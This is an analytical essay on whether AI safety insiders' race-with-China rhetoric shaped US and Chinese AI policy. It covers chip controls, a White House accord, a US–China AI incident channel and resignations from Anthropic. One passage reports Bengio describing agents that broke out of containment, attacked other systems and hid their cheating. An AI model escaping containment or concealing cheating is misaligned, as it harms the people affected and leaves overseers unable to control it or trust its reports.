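Anthropic may have influenced some details of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In March 2025 it asked the officials drafting the plan for government testing of frontier models, tighter chip controls, better security at the labs and 50 gigawatts of new power capacity. The finished plan included testing for national-security risks, stronger enforcement of chip controls, faster construction of power plants, and research into how to understand and control AI systems. Thousands of people and companies sent in comments, and many wanted more electricity, so the overlap is weak evidence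 of Anthropic's influence. If Anthropic did influence the plan, it seems to have got some safety measures into it as well.

Vice President JD Vance is the most senior official to have said he read *AI 2027*. He told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat so in May 2025. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know. He worried that China would keep going and that Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese AI.

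This is close to the dilemma facing the committee in *AI 2027*, but Vance's view of the race came before the scenario. Two months before its publication, he had told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". If the scenario affected him, it may have made him less sure, since he dismissed safety worries in February but was willing to discuss a pause in May. He is on record as having read it, but nothing in the record connects his reading to any decision.

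### Chip controls since 2024

Amodei has asked for tighter chip controls more persistently than for anything else, so they are a good test of his influence. For most of 2025 Washington did the opposite of what he wanted. In April Anthropic publicly backed a Biden-era rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world, and in May the administration withdrew it. In July it reversed its own ban on selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. By the end of the year Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200. Nvidia's lobbying and the trade talks with China explain these decisions much better than anything the insiders wrote.

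In November 2026 a new US rule restricted remote access to American chips in foreign data centres. As Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries must now identify their end users. Sellers need additional licences to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. In May, Anthropic had asked Washington to close this loophole, and Amodei had repeated the request in September.

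The timing has a more immediate explanation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned four days earlier, after scrutiny of his ties to the Chinese former head of Megaspeed. The Singapore company rents computing power to Chinese firms and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Tang also points out that Republican congressman Michael Lawler had introduced a bill on remote access in 2025, which the House had passed. The idea was therefore circulating before Anthropic's May paper.

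The way the rule was issued also suggests a dispute within the government. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau, part of the Commerce Department, to issue it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had openly disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about chips. Amodei may have helped the officials who wanted tighter limits, but it took a scandal at the largest chip seller for them to prevail.

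### Winning and guardrails in autumn 2026

Trump responded to Amodei's September essay within two days. He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears and said he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

Amodei also thinks it matters enormously who is ahead, so Trump used their shared premise to reject Amodei's conclusion. Others did the same. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) praised Trump's remark and argued that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the downloadable models that everyone else builds on. Leavy thought Amodei's plan threatened both routes. It would require somebody to test each model before release and withdraw it if it misbehaved, but nobody can withdraw a model once the public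 has downloaded it.

This is the clearest case of race language working against safety in Washington. It doesn't show that the insiders supplied the language, since Trump had been using it for years and the administration was unlikely to be following Amodei. It had blacklisted his company in February, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes him as a "MAGA bogeyman". But Amodei had spent two years arguing that democracies must stay ahead, so he was in a poor position to tell others that the lead mattered less than they thought.

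On 29 September the heads of leading AI companies signed the Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI of any kind, and federal agencies now have to use it. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The one-page document asks for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding". It is not legally enforceable, but it leaves room for later laws. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who was still advising Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

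The accord includes a version of the first step in the plan Amodei had proposed earlier that month, outside evaluators, but nothing of the second, limits on the speed of development. Washington accepted the measure that would barely affect the American lead. Amodei plausibly influenced the inclusion of outside evaluators, because he had just proposed them and was one of the signatories. But a summer of security incidents had given everyone involved a reason to want outside checks.

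### Beijing's reply to Amodei

China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", as Stan reported. The state-backed newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" for holding back China's AI and keeping the country out of global governance. Both were replying to Amodei by name, so the link between the essay and these reactions is documented.

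The ministry treated a company executive's essay as American policy while the American president was attacking the same essay. The mistake may have been deliberate, since the essay was useful for propaganda, but it could also have been sincere. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher at the Shenzhen Institute, told Global Times that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company stops being an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure". If so, officials in Beijing would have no reason to see its chief executive as a private citizen worried about safety.

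Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, objected that Amodei admits pacing AI will eventually need China's cooperation, yet wants to cut off its access to chips and openly hopes to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic competes with China's downloadable models. Amodei's case for seeking cooperation while keeping the chip controls may be sound, but it would be hard for Beijing to accept.

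These objections are mainly to the policy. Beijing would probably have been nearly as angry if Amodei had asked for the same chip controls without mentioning democracy or military dominance. The Global Times editorial did not dismiss his concern about safety, and warned that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI.

### What the hotline shows

Less than two weeks later, the two governments reached an agreement on AI. Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the second day, Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump had written that morning that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "That is China's position also" (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)).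 Xi's remarks make Trump's claim about China doubtful, although speaking about human control does not commit anyone to a limit.

At the end of the visit they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has made clear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House also announced that both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government's statement calls it AI throughout. The two governments' statements, which appear together in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are otherwise nearly identical.

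The hotline is evidence against the strongest version of the normalisation charge, that once leaders see AI as a national contest they can't cooperate on it at all. Trump wanted to win and Beijing had just accused an American executive of planning a Cold War, but the two governments still made a deal. The two countries had also cooperated on AI before. Their officials held talks on it in Geneva in May 2024, and that November President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The commission recommended its race to AGI three days after that agreement.

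But the hotline requires no inspections and takes no computers out of use, so a country can sign up to it without slowing down. The Cold War precedent is mixed. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests within two months, but they did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing into the 1980s.

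The follow-up has been modest. By 2 October Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Trump told NBC afterwards that they had agreed on the need for minimum guardrails but had not discussed what the minimum was (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

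Trump and Xi did agree that a human should be involved in any major military decision that uses AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said this had "nothing to do with competition" and argued that the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The new chip rule had come out three days before the summit. Nobody had set out to adopt Amodei's plan, but the administration was now combining chip controls with safety talks much as he had proposed, though without slowing down.

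There is some reason to think the framing made a bigger agreement harder. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their emphasis on AI's value for global competition "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together". When Vance was asked about a pause, for example, his first thought was what China would do.

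The rival explanation is that Trump doesn't want binding limits on AI from anyone. He called the fear of extinction a hoax and settled for a voluntary accord at home, where China has no say. He would probably have rejected a treaty even if no insider had mentioned China. The race framing gave him a respectable reason to refuse, and it may matter more under an undecided president.

### The links graded

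| Decision or event | Case for a link to the insiders | Main rival explanation | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | Safety-minded researchers outside the labs argued for them, and some joined the government | Fears about weapons and surveillance; earlier action against Huawei | Unsupported for the three insiders; plausible for the wider safety community |
| Commission's AGI recommendation, November 2024 | Aschenbrenner popularised the same comparison five months earlier | The commission's long-standing views; industry ties | Plausible |
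| Race aim of the AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Similar language | Trump's own policy since 2019 | Unsupported |
| Testing and chip enforcement in the same plan | Anthropic had asked for both | Many others commented too | Plausible |
| Vance's position on a pause, May 2025 | He had read *AI 2027* | He held his view of the race before it came out | Reading documented; effect on any decision unsupported |
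| Looser chip controls, 2025 | None; Anthropic opposed the changes | Nvidia's lobbying; trade talks | Unsupported |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Anthropic and Amodei had asked for it | The Nvidia scandal; pressure from Congress | Plausible |
| Outside evaluators in the White House accord, September 2026 | Amodei had just proposed them, and he signed | The summer's security incidents | Plausible |
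| Beijing's attacks on the slowdown essay, September 2026 | Officials and state media replied to it directly | Anger at the chip controls themselves | Documented |
| No US–China limits on AI development | Race language gives each side a reason to refuse | Trump's opposition to binding rules | Plausible |

The only documented effect on a government is a set of hostile statements. However, influence on policy often goes unrecorded, and the commission's drafts or the correspondence behind the Action Plan could raise or lower several of these grades. The last row would be the hardest to settle even if every file were public, because neither government is known to have offered the other a limit on AI development, so there is no known refusal whose reasons could be checked.

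## Does the rhetoric show that inside safety work feeds the race?

Even if critics proved a link between an insider's essay and a government decision, they would still have to show that insiders' safety credentials made their talk of China more persuasive (the second step of the charge against the labs) and that safety work inside the labs therefore feeds the race (the fourth). Critics connect the essays to the safety work in different ways.

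### How critics put the charge

In an online discussion about Anthropic, one commenter wondered "whether Anthropic is partially responsible for an increased international race", because Amodei had argued for an entente and spoken well of Aschenbrenner's essays. The commenter admitted to being very uncertain and mainly wanted Anthropic to talk to Chinese AI leaders and explain its reasoning. The commenter also made a good practical point, that a company that races ahead and then finds it can't safely go further will need a deal with China at a time when one is harder to get.

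Other critics blame Anthropic's good reputation more than its essays. One thinks the company has done more damage than OpenAI by making safety-minded people comfortable with commercial incentives. The same critic thinks OpenAI also had this effect while Amodei and other safety researchers worked there. In this view, people who might have campaigned against AI companies end up working for one.

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to make modern AI possible, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), which asked lab researchers whether they wanted to join an effort that might be pushing humanity towards the brink. He admitted that for years he had believed whatever let him keep doing the work he loved. He granted that staff have good reasons to stay, since they have information and resources that outsiders lack. But he rejected the argument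 that China must not automate AI research first, and each American company's claim that it alone would use the technology morally. He thinks that nobody in either country is ready to build such systems safely.

Bengio's charge is milder than the commenter's. He says the companies' safety efforts "are not sufficiently slowing a dangerous race", not that they speed it up. He also has an interest, because he was recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. LawZero has no shareholders, so his interest is much smaller than Amodei's, but he would gain if safety researchers took his advice.

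### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In a post reprinted in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought that many people at OpenAI hadn't taken in what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to be responsible. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should launch. He was hopeful that American labs could agree to slow down, but thought that preventing a global race might require something as drastic as a temporary ban on improving models.

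According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He gave up money to speak, but he kept a stake in the industry because he still owned shares in OpenAI.

He told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also said there sometimes seemed to be "maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help justify pushing ahead. This is unusually direct testimony that fear of China affects how people think inside a safety-minded lab. But he hedged the remark, had spent four months there, and mentioned OpenAI first.

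Coxon is not a safety-affiliated insider as defined here, because his job was to make models more capable. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but didn't call it fake.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, added in a personal capacity that the most senior employees were the most worried. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors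 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

Joe Benton, whom Hubinger had managed, left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes former colleagues who are terrified of the systems they help build. They feel trapped because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton thinks competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic was partly lucky not to have had an incident as bad as the attack on Hugging Face.

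These accounts partly support the charge, because people who think the danger is extreme keep working for the companies that create it and give the race as their reason. But the race they describe is mostly commercial. Benton doesn't mention China, and Marks's "less responsible" competitors could be anyone. Hubinger's reply is also unlikely to make the race respectable, because in it a company's alignment lead casts serious doubt on whether the company has the problem under control.

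### Research, reputation and politics

Critics who say safety work feeds the race may mean the research itself, the reputation a company gains from it, or the political views of people who have done it.

Some safety research has helped the companies to grow. In 2017 Amodei, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI systems on people's judgements of which behaviour was better, partly because it is hard to write down exactly what people want. OpenAI later used this method to turn a language model into ChatGPT, whose success intensified the commercial race. A halt advocate can fairly count this as safety work that sped up AI, but the work had nothing to do with anyone's arguments about China.

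Safety research also supports those arguments, though less obviously. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want the leading country to use its lead time to make AI safe, so their plans need researchers who can do that. An official who knows that serious researchers are working on alignment has less reason to fear winning the race. If the labs employed no such people, the advice to build superintelligence first and make it safe along the way would sound much worse.

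The existence of safety research helps the race argument, but much of what the researchers report weakens it. Marks says they have no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that can "nudge AIs towards better behavior". An official who heard this, and heard from Hubinger that there was no plan, would have good reason to doubt that a lead of a few months would be enough.

A defender of Anthropic answered the charge with a rough calculation. If the world spends $200 billion on making AI more capable and $0.1 billion on making it safe, a company that spends another $10 billion on capabilities and $0.9 billion on safety increases the first total by 5% and the second tenfold. It would be strange if this made the world less safe. But the calculation leaves out what competitors spend to keep up with the new company. The conclusion also depends on more money bringing a solution closer, which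 is hard to judge while the largest safety-minded lab has no plan for superintelligence.

Reputation is a more convincing link. According to one critic, dozens of people who work on making Anthropic's models more capable would refuse the same job at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but do it at Anthropic because they think it is good for Anthropic to be at the frontier. The critic gives no evidence for the number, but the motive is very plausible, and Coxon describes the same reasoning. If the critic is right, some people who would not otherwise speed up AI development do so because of Anthropic's reputation for safety.

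The reputation may also have brought in money, though this is less clear. *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, a post critical of Anthropic's founders, includes an investor's answer to people who ask why he funds AI if he fears it. He says he invests in AI and spends the proceeds on AI safety. He accepts that the criticism is fair if people should act as though they were choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. One worried investor's refusal would matter little, though a refusal by all of them might matter more. He still thinks well-known AI founders have no trouble raising funds, and Anthropic would probably have found ordinary venture capital without him. This belief was convenient for him, but Anthropic's later fundraising suggests he was right.

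A reputation for safety depends on promises that a company can change. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had removed from its charter a pledge to halt development if it failed to control its models' risks. Amodei's conditional promise to stop, made in November, partly replaces that pledge, but it is a statement in an essay and depends on what Anthropic believes.

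The effect of Anthropic's reputation is also mostly commercial. It makes people think that the company, rather than the United States, should lead. Someone can hold either view without the other, as the Trump administration evidently did when it wanted America to win while blacklisting Anthropic.

The political views of people with safety credentials are the only part of the charge that is directly about China. Two of the best-known told Americans that they had to stay ahead of China. But people with a safety background don't have to hold that view, and Miles Brundage, who had more experience in AI policy than either of them, rejected it.

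### Brundage's case against racing

Brundage spent six years at OpenAI, where he led its policy research and then advised its leaders on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI. He explained his departure in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* in October 2024, the same month that Amodei proposed the entente. He thought that neither OpenAI, nor any other frontier lab, nor the world was ready for AGI.

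He called the proposal to race a competing country as fast as possible one of the worst ideas in AI policy. He argued that a "zero-sum mentality" between democracies and autocracies makes companies more likely to cut corners on safety and security. He said it also makes an attack on Taiwan more likely, because Taiwan is central to the supply of AI chips. He wanted Western countries to make sure that other countries did not see Western AI as a threat to their safety or to the stability of their regimes. This conflicts directly with Amodei's hope that AI would help dissidents weaken authoritarian governments.

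Brundage thought the West needed to cooperate with China even though he thought Western countries would very likely keep a substantial advantage, because autocracies had enough computing power and good enough algorithms to build very sophisticated systems anyway. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) developed this into a case for a deal between President Trump and China. The two countries would still compete in some areas, but because each would have powerful AI, each would have an interest in how safely the other used it.

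His career also contains evidence for the charge. The Cairo Review traces American chip policy towards China partly to his early work on computing power and the misuse of AI. He didn't propose that policy, though he did want more money for the agency that enforces the chip controls. A safety researcher can therefore contribute to a race policy without endorsing it, if officials adopt the tool without the reasoning behind it. The commission may have done something similar with Aschenbrenner's Manhattan Project.

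Although Brundage left OpenAI, he encouraged people to work on safety and security there and called it some of OpenAI's most valuable work. He left partly because the company's limits on publishing had become too much for him, and partly because he wanted to be less biased and thought people were right to question policy ideas from the industry.

### Did credentials make the race argument more persuasive?

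People generally expect a safety researcher to urge caution, so a safety researcher's advice to race should carry more weight than an industry lobbyist's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener thinks it 50% likely that the United States should race, and that a safety researcher would recommend racing 30% of the time if it should and only 5% of the time if it shouldn't. Hearing that recommendation should raise the listener's estimate to about 86%. By the earlier arithmetic, the same recommendation from a lobbyist would raise it to only about 61%.

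Amodei is both a safety researcher and an industry lobbyist, and the effect of his rhetoric depends on which role the listener sees. Brundage's experience suggests that officials often see the lobbyist. He wrote that people often dismiss industry warnings about how fast AI is advancing as hype, and gave this as a reason to become independent. Sacks showed the same suspicion when he accused Anthropic of using talk of risk to hold back cheap models.

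Direct evidence would be a statement from an official or journalist who accepted the race argument and gave the speaker's safety record as a reason. No such statement seems to be public. Vance discussed *AI 2027* on the record, but he had feared losing to China before it appeared. Ivanka Trump recommended Aschenbrenner's essays without emphasizing his time on a safety team. This evidence is limited, and people seldom explain why they trust a writer, so a safety record could still have made the race argument more persuasive.

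There is better evidence that insiders' standing helped arguments for slowing down. After Coxon's post, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, quotes him explaining that "the very people building this technology admit" it could threaten humanity's future. Sanders had called for regulation before, so Coxon's post may have affected the bill's timing more than his views. But he did cite insiders as authorities in arguing for a halt.

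Anthropic's reputation also made Coxon's warning more newsworthy. Mills called his departure "particularly striking" because people saw Anthropic as the more cautious lab. The Associated Press was more sceptical of that reputation, reporting that Anthropic "has long pitched itself" as safety-minded and that both Anthropic and OpenAI aimed to outpace Chinese companies.

Coxon's case fits the arithmetic above. Listeners expect people who build more capable models to defend them, so a warning from one of these people is stronger evidence than the same warning from a safety researcher. His post had more than 115 million views by early evening on 9 September. Someone who wanted to persuade the public to halt AI would do better with a few more capabilities researchers like him than with another safety team.

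### Who wrote the race texts

The labs' defenders can point out that safety teams didn't write the best-known arguments for staying ahead of China. Amodei wrote his as a chief executive, and Anthropic published its 2028 paper as a company. Aschenbrenner had worked on a safety team at OpenAI, but he published his essays after the company fired him.

Advocates of a halt answer that the safety teams let others speak for them. One critic has urged Anthropic's employees to stop deferring to Amodei on politics. Hubinger and Marks have shown that staff can contradict the company's public image without being fired immediately, so their colleagues could say that they disagree with the company about China. Some lab employees came close to doing so in comments they added to the July statement on pacing, but the statement itself didn't mention China.

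This answer shows at most that safety staff failed to object. Many of them may agree with Amodei, and others may think geopolitics is outside their expertise. Failing to object does much less to feed a race than the charge requires.

### Whether the language needs safety staff

Race language also comes from people with no reputation for safety to lend, such as Trump, Schmidt's commission and Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

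OpenAI provides a rough test. It disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, and when Brundage left that October, it distributed most of his AGI Readiness team among other teams. If safety staff were an important source of the race language, OpenAI should have used less of it after losing much of its best-known safety staff. Instead, it cited competition with China in its March 2025 requests to the White House. The test is imperfect because OpenAI still employed other safety researchers and had gained commercial reasons to talk about China.

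Halt advocates have a better answer. Trump and Huang can persuade people who already want America to win but are unlikely to persuade those who fear extinction, whereas Amodei might. If he convinces worried people that stopping is impossible, fewer of them will campaign for a treaty, fund those who do, or refuse to work at a lab. On this account, the most important audience for the race argument is the AI safety community, and safety credentials matter because that community respects them.

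There is some evidence for this. Bengio quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and concluded that "the best thing they can do is put their head down" and make their own work as safe as possible. Marks and Benton describe similar reasoning. But none of them says that these colleagues got the idea from Amodei's essays, and anyone who works at a frontier lab can see the competition every day. The order in these accounts is also the reverse of the charge's fourth step, because the belief in an unstoppable race comes first and keeps people in safety jobs. Their work then feeds the race only if it helps the company move faster, through better products or easier recruitment.

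That commercial version of the charge holds up fairly well, but it would apply to Anthropic even if Amodei had never written about China.

### Whether the warnings need insiders

Defenders also say that the public would know much less about the dangers if worried people stayed out of the labs. Kokotajlo and Coxon could describe their employers' conduct because they had seen it. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan is stronger evidence than an outsider's guess would be.

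A halt advocate can reply that many of these warnings come from people leaving the labs. Steven Adler, a safety researcher, also warned about the pace of AI after he left OpenAI. The January 2025 Fortune article that reported his warning also quoted Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor, who called the AGI race "a race towards the edge of a cliff". Yoshua Bengio has never needed a job at a frontier lab to be heard. In September, the UN Security Council invited him to speak about the recent incidents. He told it that the companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks but said they were locked in a race (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

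But Bengio's speech depended on facts that insiders at the companies had to provide. He described agents that had broken out of their containment, attacked other systems and hidden their cheating, most of which an outsider could not have discovered alone. Brundage accepted that he would lose some information by leaving OpenAI, though he thought enough was public to justify urgency.

Benton's choice to check the companies from METR offers a way around this problem. He thinks that an AI company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing, and that governments won't find the will to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see this happening. If laws gave outside evaluators real access, as Amodei now proposes, the public would depend less on employees who speak up, and following Bengio's advice to leave would mean giving up less. Until then, a safety researcher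 who leaves loses access that an outsider can't easily replace.

Coxon's resignation shows that leaving can have a large effect, but not that a hundred resignations would have a hundred times the effect. Later resignations may get less attention than the first from a lab known for caution. If that many people left, those who remained would also be the least worried about the danger. Benton's former colleagues fear this, but the same fear can justify staying at any company indefinitely.

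Bengio's call could eventually provide evidence about the fourth step. If many safety researchers left the frontier labs, and the labs then found it harder to recruit engineers or to convince officials that they could manage a race, the halt advocates' account would look much stronger. If the labs replaced them and kept talking about China, as OpenAI did after its departures in 2024, that would suggest the race had never depended on those researchers.
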